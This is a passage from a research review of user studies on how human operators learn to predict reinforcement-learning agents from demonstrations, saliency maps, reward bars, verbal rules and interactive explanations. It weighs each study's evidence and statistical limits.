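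In a grid, any detour between the same two points adds an even number of actions, so further choices about a single crossing cannot narrow the range of possible penalties for mud. The range does not need to be narrower, because someone who believes the penalty is either 2.5 or 3.5 will correctly predict what the robot does whenever it has to choose between one crossing and a detour.

### Do people infer goals this precisely?

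Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, tested how well such reasoning describes real viewers, a year before Huang's work on critical states. They simulated a self-driving car on a three-lane road with one other vehicle, in 21,216 different situations. In some, the other vehicle made no difference. In the rest, the car had two strategies to choose from. Depending on the situation, it could merge ahead of the other vehicle or behind it, follow a vehicle in front or overtake it, or respond to a tailgating driver by speeding up or changing lanes. It chose by weighing five features: closeness to the other vehicle, acceleration, departure from its initial speed, turning and distance from its goal. The researchers gave fairly little weight to keeping away from other cars.

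They modelled a viewer who starts with a probability for each candidate set of weights, θ, and updates it after watching the car's trajectories ξ₁, …, ξₙ:

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(ξ₁ | θ) · … · P(ξₙ | θ).

The models differ in P(ξ | θ), which measures how well a trajectory ξ fits a candidate θ. In exact inference, it is 1 if the trajectory is the best possible one under θ, and 0 otherwise. With this model, a single clip was enough to identify the car's weights, because every other candidate would have driven at least slightly differently. No human viewer could do this, because she would have to know the car's exact position at every moment and compute the best trajectory for each candidate.

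Huang and colleagues therefore allowed for imprecision in two ways. Let d be the distance between the trajectory in the clip and the one a candidate would have produced. A viewer might keep only the candidates for which d is below a threshold τ. Or she might keep them all but multiply each one's probability by e^(−λd), so that poor matches become unlikely. The table shows what each kind of viewer would conclude about three candidates that start out equally likely, using made-up distances, τ = 2 and λ = 0.5.

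| Candidate | Distance from the clip | Exact | Threshold | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0 | 100% | 50% | 62% |
| Moderate | 1 | 0% | 50% | 37% |
| Cautious | 8 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

They also tried three measures of distance. The first was the difference in reward, calculated with the candidate's own weights. The second was the average physical distance between the two trajectories. The third treated trajectories as identical if they followed the same strategy, such as merging ahead, and as infinitely far apart otherwise. The threshold and gradual versions are equivalent under the third measure, so there were five approximate models. For each model, a program built a sequence of up to ten clips, each time adding the clip that most increased the modelled viewer's belief in the true weights.

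The researchers assumed that people are teachable but imprecise, so they chose values of τ and λ at which the modelled viewer would benefit from several clips. Because they did not fit these values to data from people, the experiment tested their guesses about human imprecision as well as the general idea.

The study recruited 191 people and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw the clips chosen for one model, then six new situations with four possible trajectories in each. Participants picked the trajectory that best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct answer earned them points equal to their confidence rating, and a wrong answer lost them the same number.

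The number of clips had almost no relation to how well people did (r = 0.03). This suggests that simply adding clips is a poor way to teach, though extra clips could still be useful, because the sequences also differed in what they showed. The best results came from the model that used physical distance and a threshold, which did significantly better than exact inference (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference. Huang and colleagues picked out the best of five models after seeing the results, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

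For a more practical comparison, another 28 people in a follow-up saw eight randomly chosen situations, most of which revealed little about the car's priorities. The best model's clips led to higher average scores than the random ones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.23). Clips chosen for exact inference seemed to do worse than random ones, so using the wrong model of the learner may be worse than using none.

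### Seeing one strategy can be worse than seeing neither

Huang and colleagues then looked at which situations people had misjudged. Participants tended to do well if they had seen the strategy that the car used in the test. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than people who had seen neither strategy. For example, people who had seen the car merge ahead of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to think that it would always merge ahead.

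To measure this, the researchers counted the examples of the correct strategy that people had seen. If people had seen none, the score was minus the number of examples they had seen of the opposite strategy. This score correlated strongly with performance (r = 0.83), but the researchers devised it after noticing the pattern in the same data.

They then changed the selection program. It still chose clips for their effect on the modelled viewer, but once further clips would hardly increase her belief in the true weights, it added clips of any strategies not yet shown. In a new experiment with 53 retained participants, some saw this sequence and others saw one random clip of each strategy. The new sequence beat the original random clips (p = 0.049), but one random clip of each strategy did not (p = 0.159).

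Huang and colleagues conclude that both coverage and the learner model are useful, but the evidence for the learner model is weak. One result was just below the usual threshold for significance and another was above it, which does not show that the two sequences differed from each other. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple comparisons. The six test situations included one for each strategy in merging, following and tailgating, so people who had seen every strategy had also seen a version of every test.

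The warning about one-sided examples is still useful, and a developer can act on it without a model of anyone's beliefs. If a clip shows the car pushing ahead, the operator should also see a situation in which it gives way. To choose such examples, the developer has to know which strategies the car uses. Huang and colleagues could list eight classes of behaviour for one car and one other vehicle, but a car in city traffic has far more, and the developer may not have thought of all of them.

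The result also shows a weakness in the theory that people infer reward weights. If they did, even approximately, viewers who saw the car merge ahead once should have learned something about when it would hold back. Huang and colleagues suggest that viewers may first guess which strategy the car will choose and then imagine its exact trajectory, or may copy its behaviour without inferring a goal.

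### Why the most informative clips were hard to learn from

Lee and colleagues started from the same point but focused more on how people learn in classrooms. Their 2021 study built on an algorithm by Brown and Niekum that finds a small set of demonstrations for a perfect learner. The algorithm collects all the constraints that an agent's behaviour could reveal and removes the redundant ones. It then repeatedly adds the demonstration that covers the most remaining constraints, until none are left.

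Lee and colleagues suspected that the most informative clips would contain too much for a person to absorb. In their first experiment, 54 people learned about agents in three grid worlds from two or three clips each. The participants knew which features affected the reward but not their weights, and then had to find the best route in new layouts. Those who saw the most informative clips found it 61% of the time, compared with 65% for moderately informative clips and 67% for the least informative. These differences were not statistically significant, but the theory had predicted the opposite order. Participants also tended to rate the most informative clips as the least informative.

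A second experiment tested scaffolding, a teaching technique that starts with simple material and gradually makes it harder. The 108 participants saw five clips per task. Some saw them in order of increasing information, some in the reverse order, and some saw only highly informative clips. Overall scores hardly differed. On the hardest tests, people who had seen only highly informative clips did better than those who had started with easy ones (46% against 34%), which may partly be because the hard tests looked like the highly informative clips.

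Making the clips visually simple helped more. Some participants saw clips with few irrelevant objects and as little change as possible from one clip to the next, such as a single new patch of mud. On the hardest tests they were right 45% of the time, compared with 31% for people whose clips were cluttered and dissimilar. When only the mud changes and the robot takes a different route, learners can easily tell that the mud is the reason.

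Lee and colleagues concluded that their measure of information was partly to blame. It rated a clip as equally informative the first and second time someone saw it. It also compared the robot's route with alternatives that no viewer would consider. The program generated these alternatives by changing one action along the route and then letting the robot continue as well as it could. In some of them, the robot could step aside to avoid mud and then go through mud anyway, which makes no sense under any reward function.

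Their 2022 method instead starts from what a viewer might expect. The program samples many sets of weights that the viewer could still believe after the clips she has seen so far. For each one, it compares the route the robot would take under those weights with the robot's real route. It then selects the clip that would shrink the set of possible beliefs by the largest factor. For example, a viewer who has seen only the two-action detour may think mud is terrible and expect the robot to take the four-action detour as well. A clip of the robot driving through the mud corrects this.

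In a study of 216 people, Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the new method and their earlier one. On easy tests, people did worse with clips that defied their expectations (83% correct, against 90%), but on hard tests they did better (44%, against 37%). They also rated these clips as more effortful and watched them slightly more often. Introducing the features a few at a time had no clear effect.

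Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the operator's work. The tests contained equal numbers of easy, medium and hard layouts, but an operator may face easy situations far more often. A test was "hard" if few of the weights that a viewer was likely to believe would give the right route, so an easy situation could still be dangerous. If the extra mistakes on easy tests involved emergencies, the clips would have made the operator a worse supervisor.

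Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, arrive at a similar rule from theory. At each step, their method chooses the demonstration with the largest value of

∏ₜ π_E(aₜ | sₜ) / π_L(aₜ | sₜ),

where π_E gives the probability of each action under the target policy and π_L gives its probability under the learner's current policy. If a car brakes in some state with probability 0.9 and the learner would have said 0.1, that step contributes a factor of 9. If the learner would have said 0.8, it contributes only about 1.1. The method therefore favours behaviour that is typical of the agent but surprising to the learner.

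This rule has the advantage of needing only the learner's predictions, not a theory of how the learner revises them. Yengera and colleagues show that it suits both learners who infer rewards and learners who imitate, but they tested it only on machine learners. The results with people suggest that surprise helps only up to a point, because a clip that contradicts everything a viewer believes may just confuse her.

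### Adjusting the examples to the learner's answers

A sequence chosen in advance also depends on the viewer learning what the program predicts. If she misunderstands the second clip, the program will have chosen the third for someone with different beliefs. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, addressed this by testing viewers along the way. They aimed for material that a student cannot yet master alone but can with help, which the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development.

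Their program represents her beliefs by a large number of "particles", each of which is one possible set of reward weights. Each particle has a probability, and together they show what she is likely to think. When she sees the robot go round the mud, particles in which mud costs at least 2 are consistent with the clip. The program leaves their relative probabilities unchanged and reduces the others by a factor of

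e^(κ μ·x).

Here x is the particle's position on the sphere of weights and μ is the direction that points furthest into the consistent half. The product μ·x is 0 at the boundary and falls to −1 at the opposite extreme. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024), a doctoral thesis that covers the same work, gives κ as 2. Even the least consistent belief therefore keeps about 14% (e⁻²) of its relative probability, which allows for the possibility that she misunderstood the clip.

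The program then asks her to draw the robot's route in a new layout. If she draws it straight through the mud when a two-action detour is available, she seems to think the penalty for mud is less than 2, and the program shifts probability towards such beliefs. If her answer contradicts almost all the particles, the program adds new ones that fit it.

After a wrong answer, the learner sees the correct route next to her own, followed by a new example aimed at that mistake and another test. If she gets this wrong too, she takes more tests with feedback until she answers correctly. She then moves on to the next lesson, for example on whether the robot will go out of its way to recharge. Where possible, a lesson introduces one constraint at a time, such as the minimum penalty for mud and then the maximum.

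Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people and analysed the results of 204, with 68 in each of three groups. Everyone learned two tasks, the delivery task and a harder one in which a robot could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. Abstract shapes replaced the mud and other objects so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The "open-loop" group saw clips chosen in advance by the 2022 method. The "partial" group also received tests and feedback, and the "full" group received the complete programme, including remedial examples and tests. In every group, the median number of clips and tests was 11 for the delivery task and 22 for the skateboard task.

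Participants then predicted the robot's route in six new layouts per task. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward a participant's route would earn than the robot's own.

| Teaching | Average regret | Delivery task | Skateboard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Partial | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Full | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Full teaching reduced average regret by 43% compared with open-loop teaching (p = 0.027), which showed a sequence of clips that an earlier version of the method had chosen for a modelled learner. Most of the improvement came from the skateboard task. In the delivery task, each wasted action adds about 0.21 to regret, so average regret fell from roughly one wasted action per route to three-quarters of one.

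Partial teaching did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the study does not show that the remedial examples, or the detailed model of beliefs used to choose them, added anything to ordinary tests and feedback. It does support full teaching as a whole, at least for harder tasks. The groups were matched on the median number of clips and tests, but people who struggled in the full group received more teaching.

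Two of Lee's other results qualify this success. The groups did not differ significantly when he scored each route as simply right or wrong. When he asked participants to guess the reward weights, only 40 of the 68 people with full teaching got the signs right for the delivery task, and 37 for the skateboard task. Many of them did not know whether something helped or hurt the robot, even after lessons designed to teach that. Lee takes this as a sign that people do not carry out inverse reinforcement learning as the program models it. The teaching may work partly because practice and correction also help people who reason in other ways.

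Lee also tested a group who could see the numerical weights throughout the tests but received no demonstrations. Their average regret was 0.66, compared with 0.24 for full teaching and 0.22 for people who received both. Full teaching cut regret by 64% relative to the weights alone, a figure that AIhub also gives and that is easy to confuse with the 43%. The difference was especially large in the skateboard task, where regret was 1.07 with the weights and 0.33 with full teaching, because it is hard to see at a glance whether a skateboard is worth fetching, even for someone who knows that it lowers the penalty for each step.

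However, people with full teaching had also practised finding routes, while those with only the numbers had not. Participants rated the numbers easier to use, and the numbers may be enough for simple tasks. All these studies also assume that the viewer already knows which features matter. Each of Lee's grid worlds had three, and Huang and colleagues' car had five. An operator watching a real car would have to discover the features as well as their weights, and a program that modelled her beliefs would have to guess which features she had in mind.

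### Wrong examples and real failures

A teacher can turn the mistakes people commonly make on tests into examples. In mathematics lessons, pupils sometimes study an incorrect solution, explain the error and correct it. Narayan (2025) tried this with the delivery and skateboard tasks in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*. All participants saw the same correct demonstrations. In the practice tests, one group predicted the robot's route, a second group predicted the route and explained their predictions, and a third saw an incorrect route, explained what was wrong with it, and then drew and explained the correct one. The incorrect routes came from the most common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data.

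Thirty-nine people took part, in groups of 12 to 14, and 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The type of practice had no significant effect on either test. The groups that explained their answers or corrected errors did slightly better on the second test than on the first, while the comparison group did slightly worse. Narayan sees this as a sign of better retention, which would fit some of the classroom research. But these differences were not significant either, and five of the 13 people who had only explained their predictions did not return. If people who had struggled were more likely to drop out, the group's average would have risen without anyone remembering more.

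The results do not show that erroneous examples help, but the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. With groups of 12 and 14, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were larger than one standard deviation, which is a very large effect for a change in teaching method. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

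They also don't cover showing an agent's failures. An erroneous example corrects a mistake in the viewer's mental model by showing something the agent would not do, whereas a failure clip shows something it really does. Suppose an operator sees a clip of a car pulling out in front of a lorry. She should learn that the car would wait if the clip is an erroneous example, but that she should be ready to brake if it is a recording of a failure. A training course that used both would have to label them clearly, because anyone who mixed them up would learn the opposite of what she needed.

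Real failures are also hard to fit into teaching based on reward weights. The theory assumes that the agent chooses the best action according to its rewards, so every action reveals something about them. But a car may hit a cyclist because low sun blinded its camera, even if its reward function gives collisions an enormous penalty. Someone who watches a clip of the crash and reasons as the theory expects would conclude that the car's reward function gives little weight to cyclists' safety. She might then take over whenever a cyclist appears, even on cloudy days when the car would cope, and fail to expect trouble when the sun hides a pedestrian. The clip alone may not correct her, because a car that fails to detect a cyclist can behave exactly like one that gives little weight to hitting them.

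## The case that examples need explanation or practice

A recording shows what an agent did but not why. The operator has to infer the reason, and the reason she infers determines what she expects next time. For example, if she sees a self-driving car hit a cyclist in low sun, she may blame the car's priorities when the real cause is its camera. Some researchers therefore want to add explanations to the examples, or let operators practise and correct their mistakes.

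Even in a tiny world, many policies can fit the same few clips. An agent that chooses between two actions in each of 20 situations could follow any of 2²⁰ policies, or about a million. Clips of five situations still leave 2¹⁵, or 32,768, because the agent could take either action in each of the other 15. People narrow these down by assuming that the agent follows some sensible rule, but this fails when two sensible rules fit the same clips.

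In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe a robot on a simulated rescue mission. The robot moves east, which it would do whether it cleared rubble as soon as it found any or explored every room first, and only its next move shows which strategy it is following. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4 recordings of the robot's states and actions and asked it to explain ambiguous moves like this one. When the robot was exploring first, GPT-4 identified its strategy in none of 20 cases, because it assumed that a rescue robot would put rubble and victims first. When it was given a list of the conditions that led to the move, it was right in 90% of cases. The study tested an old model rather than human operators, but people also start with an idea of how a sensible agent behaves.

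A defender of examples would add a clip in which the two rules lead to different moves. That solves the problem if the person choosing the clips has thought of both rules.

### Saliency maps

One way to make a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced an agent, is to cover each part in turn and measure how much the agent's output changes. Huber and colleagues used a different method, which starts with the Q-value of the chosen action and divides it among the units of the neural network, working backwards until every pixel has a share. If Rⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ is the share of unit j in layer l, then

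Σⱼ Rⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ = Q(s, a)

for every layer l. Pixels with positive shares count as evidence for the action and pixels with negative shares as evidence against it.

The researchers laid these maps over clips of three Pac-Man agents. One had trained on the normal score, one was rewarded only for power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. The 133 participants saw clips of either important or likely moments, with or without maps. They described each agent's strategy, selected up to three objects that mattered most to it, and chose the better player from each pair. In most cases, the maps did not significantly improve their answers, though some evidence suggested that maps helped people work out what information an agent relied on.

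People may also misread the maps. *Explain Your Move* (2019) introduced a more selective kind of saliency map. It concluded, partly from tests with people and chess positions, that these maps were easier to interpret than earlier kinds. Towers and colleagues later used this method in their test of whether people could identify a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal. Participants were right 22.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. When the agent's goal was to lose lives, for example, participants gave eating dots as the goal in 37 of 100 answers.

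Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map helps only if the same things are important to people and to the network for the same goal. A map that highlights a ghost does not show whether the agent is trying to avoid it, eat it or run into it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) had already pointed out that researchers often used saliency maps to explain agents' behaviour without evidence that the maps were useful for this.

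### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition shows what the agent expects to gain or lose from each action. The designer divides the reward into types, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type c. It then chooses the action with the highest total,

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

For the toy car behind the braking lorry, the parts would be as follows.

| Action | Completed steps | Lane changes | Crashes | Total |
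|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Change lane | 10 | −0.5 | 0 | 9.5 |

An operator who sees these numbers as a bar chart knows that the car changes lanes to avoid a crash, not because it prefers the other lane. The bars come from the calculation that selects the action, whereas most saliency maps come from a separate analysis done afterwards.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested reward bars with 127 people and four driving agents, then with 159 people and three Pac-Man agents. Participants saw either important states selected by HIGHLIGHTS or a random sample, in which frequent states are more likely to appear. Half the groups watched short videos, and the others saw still images with the bars. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants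 said which the agent preferred, or that it was indifferent.

People who saw the bars answered significantly more questions correctly in both studies. Showing important states worked better than showing frequent ones only in the Pac-Man videos, and bars with important states had no significant overall advantage over bars with frequent states. The table shows how many people correctly ranked two preferences that were close in strength.

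| What participants saw | Driver that prefers speeding up to changing lanes | Pac-Man that prefers ghosts to ordinary pills |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of frequent states | 18% | 12% |
| Videos of important states | 26% | 30% |
| Frequent states with bars | 44% | 20% |
| Important states with bars | 55% | 31% |

With three possible answers, guessing would be right a third of the time. Bars raised accuracy above that level for the driver, but no group exceeded it for Pac-Man. The combination had the highest accuracy in both columns, though for Pac-Man it led videos of important states by only one percentage point.

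People's understanding improved more than their satisfaction or confidence, which differed little between the groups. However, the test questions were about priorities, which the bars show almost directly, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have favoured the bars. They did not ask participants to predict what an agent would do. The method also requires a reward that divides into parts people can understand. A car's reward might divide into speed, comfort and safety, but a reward learned from people's overall ratings of its driving might not.

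### Different explanations, different mental models

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how saliency maps and reward bars affected what people believed about a single agent. The agent played a strategy game in which it had to attack one quarter of the map each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged. The 124 participants were not computer scientists and had never taken an AI course. On each of 14 turns, they predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did. One group saw only this, while the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both.

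At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. People who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars improved the descriptions overall (p = 0.012), but the evidence that saliency maps did so was weaker (p = 0.086).

Participants who saw reward bars also described the agent differently. They were about half of all participants, but they accounted for 36 of the 46 who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score and all eight who noticed what Anderson and colleagues call its "paranoia". The agent expected penalties for harming allies even when it was about to attack an enemy, because it had sometimes attacked allies at random while exploring during training, and its Q-values still reflected those losses. The trained agent seemed never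 to attack an ally if it had another option, so recordings of its actions would not have revealed this mistaken expectation directly.

Fifteen people mentioned that the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die, sometimes making suicidal attacks, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. If the maps had no effect, a split at least this favourable to them would occur about 15% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. Anderson and colleagues also chose these themes from a list of 18 because they showed interesting differences. The result for reward bars is more convincing, because a split of eight to none would rarely happen by chance.

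Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. On four turns, at least 75% of people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to help. On two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and every group did worse than guessing. On three turns, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Some participants with both tried to take everything they had seen into account, when the simple rule of attacking the enemy with the lowest health would have given the right answer.

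In Anderson and colleagues' study, no group's predictions improved over the 14 turns, even though participants learned the correct answer each time. This suggests that practice alone may not be enough. Everyone saw the same turns, and a lesson from one turn often did not apply to the next. The closed-loop teaching developed by Lee, Simmons and Admoni, which chose new examples to correct each learner's mistakes, did reduce people's errors.

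### Rules and explanations in words

A verbal rule can spare the operator from having to find a pattern herself. After ten clips of a car missing traffic lights, she may not realise that they all show rain at night, but one sentence would make this clear. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, cite an earlier study of their own in which people described groups of cases where an AI system did much better or much worse than a person. Only half the participants described the groups accurately, and that half later performed significantly better than the rest. Their understanding may have helped them, or they may have been more careful.

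Mozannar and colleagues therefore automated the descriptions. Their program starts with records of people doing a task both alone and with advice from an AI system. It places similar cases close together in an abstract space and looks for regions where people rely on the AI too much or too little. The gain from teaching a rule about region N is

G(N) = Σ_{i∈N} [loss from people's usual choice − loss from following the rule].

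Suppose a region contains 200 images of rainy nights. People usually ignore the AI there and get 120 right, while the AI gets 160 right. If each error counts as a loss of 1, a rule to use the AI's answer has a gain of 40. The program also requires that a region be neither too small nor too large, and that most of its cases call for the same advice.

A language model then describes the region. The program looks for counterexamples inside and outside the region, and the model uses them to refine the description. For example, if the first description is "night-time roads" but the region contains only wet roads at night, images of dry roads at night would show that the description is too broad.

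People learned these rules in an onboarding session before they started work. Compared with no onboarding, the session improved the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2% when they had to spot traffic lights in noisy road images. It had no effect when they answered multiple-choice questions, and showing the program's recommendations without onboarding made people less accurate on that task. The study measured people's decisions, which matter more than their satisfaction. But the AI advised on separate questions and did not act over many steps. The comparison with no onboarding also does not show whether rules teach more than a good set of examples.

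Zhang and colleagues explained single moves in words. They trained a decision tree to imitate the agent, extracted the conditions that led to its current action, and had a language model turn them into an explanation. Twenty-nine people watched the rescue robots, predicted the next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4.0 times as high with the decision-tree explanations as with none, and 14.2 times as high as with explanations a language model wrote from raw recordings. This suggests that the explanations from raw recordings were worse than none. The decision-tree explanations did not differ significantly from those written by a human expert.

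This is good evidence that the right explanation can improve prediction. However, participants predicted the robot's next move just after reading an explanation of its current one. The study did not test whether they could later predict the robot in new situations without help, as an operator would have to.

### Letting the operator ask

A fixed set of examples may not cover what a particular operator wants to know, so some systems let people describe a situation and ask what the agent would do in it. Huber and colleagues see these queries and summaries as complementary, since a summary can cover important situations that nobody has asked about.

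*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* tested written answers to questions about when a team of rescue robots does a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. Each robot acts on its own limited view, so the order of some tasks varies. The program that writes the answers simulates many missions to separate conditions that must hold from conditions that may matter. An answer might be that a fire must be out before two robots rescue a victim, and that another robot may also have to clear a path.

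Twenty-one people predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with these answers than with an older method's, for all three types of question. They also rated the new answers higher on every measure. In the companion study of team summaries, people answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly with the new summary and 3.1 with a separate flowchart for each robot. The flowcharts could mislead people because a robot's most likely plan may not be part of the team's most likely plan.

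Both studies measured whether people could use the information they were given, and the researchers had chosen the questions in advance. In practice, an operator might not know that she needs to ask about fires, just as she might not notice that an important clip is missing from a summary.

When an agent does something unexpected, an operator may want to know what would have made it behave as she expected. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, answered this question with images. Their agent uses a network that predicts the result of each action. They trained a second network to work backwards from the result of the action a person wanted to a situation in which the agent would have chosen that action.

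Seventy people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a game and had to identify what had changed in its surroundings. Those who also saw images of what the agent had expected were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the others. Guessing among the 16 possible answers would be right about 6% of the time. However, each agent had trained in a single, unchanging world, so the images were close to pictures of the room before someone moved or removed something. Differences would be harder to spot with an agent that had trained in many rooms. People who saw the images also reported more trust in the system, although the agent had failed in all four scenarios.

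He and Lim (2026), in *From Control to Foresight*, propose showing people an agent's possible futures before they approve its next step. In their example, a language-model agent wants to book a cheap flight with a one-hour layover. Someone who sees only the agent's proposal might approve it. A preview would show that this option has a 30% risk of delay and that a later flight avoids the risk for $50 more. It might also include a flight to a different airport that the traveller had not considered. The designer has to decide how many futures to show, how far ahead and in how much detail.

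A preview is an example made for the decision at hand, so the operator does not have to judge whether an old clip still applies. But it shows a prediction rather than something the agent has done. He and Lim warn that language models may invent details, miss important dependencies or be too optimistic when they simulate the future. They present no user study, so it is unknown whether previews would improve people's decisions.

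### Recordings are facts, explanations are claims

Supporters of examples can reply that a recorded action is a fact about the agent, whereas an explanation may be false. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this gap can be. It represents an agent's behaviour as a graph in which each node is a group of similar states and each arrow is an action, with estimates of expected reward and risk. The 270 participants watched videos of navigation agents, saw the estimates, the graph or both, and answered questions about what the agents would do, why, and whether they would succeed.

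For agents with a safety mechanism, people were right 77.4% of the time with both the graph and the estimates, 73.7% with the graph alone and 68.9% with the estimates alone. For agents under attack without such a mechanism, people were right 60.4% of the time with the graph, whether or not they also had the estimates. But the graphs matched only 32% to 34% of the real actions of agents with a safety mechanism, and 43% of those of the unprotected agent under attack. People gave more correct answers about the agents whose actions the graphs matched least. The questions were about general behaviour, so a rough graph may have been good enough to answer them, but an operator who relied on it to predict a specific action would often have been wrong.

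People are also poor at noticing false explanations. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to mark false statements or faulty reasoning, and found no significant relationship between the errors they marked and the actual errors. False content generally did not affect how well participants predicted the robot's behavior or which explanation they preferred. Participants predicted much better with the decision-tree explanations than with those from raw recordings, but did not significantly prefer them. Some admitted that an explanation did not match the robot's strategy but liked it because it could have been true of another robot.

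False explanations could still be harmful despite these results. With only 29 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and a false detail may not matter until the situation changes. If someone reads that a robot turned east to avoid a fire when it was really heading for an unexplored room, she might still predict its next step correctly, but she would be wrong about what it does when there is no fire.

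The goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues provides the best support for recordings. Of the 100 participants, 44 identified at least three of the four goals correctly with videos of the agent in similar situations, and no more than nine did so with any other method. One alternative described the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. People identified the right goal 34.9% of the time with this method, and did well mainly with the agent that was trying to lose lives (50.5%). Only that agent expected negative rewards, so people could recognise it from a minus sign without understanding how it played.

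Videos had limits too. Viewers were 69.3% accurate for the agent that pursued energy pills and ghosts but 40.5% accurate for the one that ate dots, which they often mistook for the first. Because the study used videos and explanations only as alternatives, it shows that a video can be more informative than a poor explanation, but not whether adding a good explanation to a video would help.

The reply also leaves out the explanations that viewers can form when none is given. It may be a fact that the car hit the cyclist, but "the car ignores cyclists" is the operator's own explanation, and nobody has checked it. The objection is also weaker for reward bars, because they show values the agent uses to make its choice. Those values can be wrong, as with Anderson and colleagues' paranoid agent, but an operator would benefit from knowing that.

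### Which additions are worth the time

Explanations take time that an operator could spend on more examples. If a set of reward bars takes thirty seconds to read, the operator could watch three ten-second clips instead. Huber and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues, and Singh and colleagues compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained. They did not give the group without explanations extra examples to fill the time, so even their positive results do not show that explanation was the best use of that time.

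Using several explanations together can slow people down considerably. In Anderson and colleagues' study, people with both saliency maps and reward bars took longer on every turn than the time added by each one separately would predict. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. Singh and colleagues' images, however, added no measurable time. Participants spent an average of 3.55 minutes on each scenario with the images and 3.68 without, probably because the images saved them from searching for the cause.

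On this evidence, saliency maps are not worth adding to a short course for operators, because they take effort to interpret, rarely improved people's answers and sometimes pointed them to the wrong goal. Reward bars are more useful when an operator needs to know which trade-offs an agent will make, such as giving up comfort for speed, but there is little evidence that they help her predict its next action. Verbal rules should take the least effort per situation, because one sentence can cover thousands of cases. So far they have succeeded once and failed once, both times with AI advisers, so a developer should test each rule on operators before relying on it.

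Anderson and colleagues suggest providing explanations on demand, so that people don't spend time on them in easy situations. This would suit an operator who knows she is confused. But many of Towers and colleagues' participants were confident in wrong answers, and someone who is sure she understands the agent has no reason to ask for an explanation.

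## How people generalise from a few examples

Researchers disagree about how people extend a few examples to situations they have not seen. People may infer the agent's goal and work out what it would do next. They may recall the most similar case they have seen and expect the same action. Or they may assume the agent would do what they would do. If a developer chooses examples with only one of these approaches in mind, the examples can mislead people who generalise differently.

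### Three viewers of the same car

Suppose a self-driving car finds its lane blocked and can either wait or take a detour. Because driving uses energy, the car counts a minute of detour as equal to two minutes of waiting, so it takes the detour only if the wait would be more than twice as long as the detour.

Two clips are nearly enough for a viewer who infers the car's goals to predict its choices. In both clips, the detour takes 5 minutes. The car waits when the blockage will last 9 minutes and takes the detour when it will last 11. The viewer can work out that the car treats a minute of driving as equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.2 minutes of waiting, and can then predict its choice for a detour of any length unless the choice is close.

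A viewer who imitates the most similar clip could predict wrongly after seeing the same two clips. If the next blockage lasts 20 minutes and the detour takes 15, she expects a detour, because 20 minutes is closer to the 11-minute clip than to the 9-minute one. But the car waits, because 20 minutes is less than twice the detour time. She needs clips of long detours as well as short ones.

Suppose a viewer would take the faster route herself and assumes the car would too. She is right about the car if the wait is shorter than the detour or more than twice as long, and wrong in between. The 11-minute clip only confirms what she already expects. The best clips for her show cases she would get wrong, such as the car waiting 15 minutes instead of taking a 10-minute detour. To find these cases, the developer has to know what she would do.

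### Matching the examples to the viewer

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared goal inference with imitation. They looked for the set T of k states and actions that maximises

ρ(π̂(T, M), π\*),

where M is a model of the learner, π̂ is the policy this learner would reconstruct from T, π\* is the agent's real policy, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

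Their goal-inferring learner uses a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, and to choose its examples they adapted the algorithm by Brown and Niekum on which Lee and colleagues also built. Their imitating learner links states according to their similarity v(s, s′), and gives each possible assignment of actions a probability proportional to

exp(−(β/2) Σ v(s, s′)(a − a′)²).

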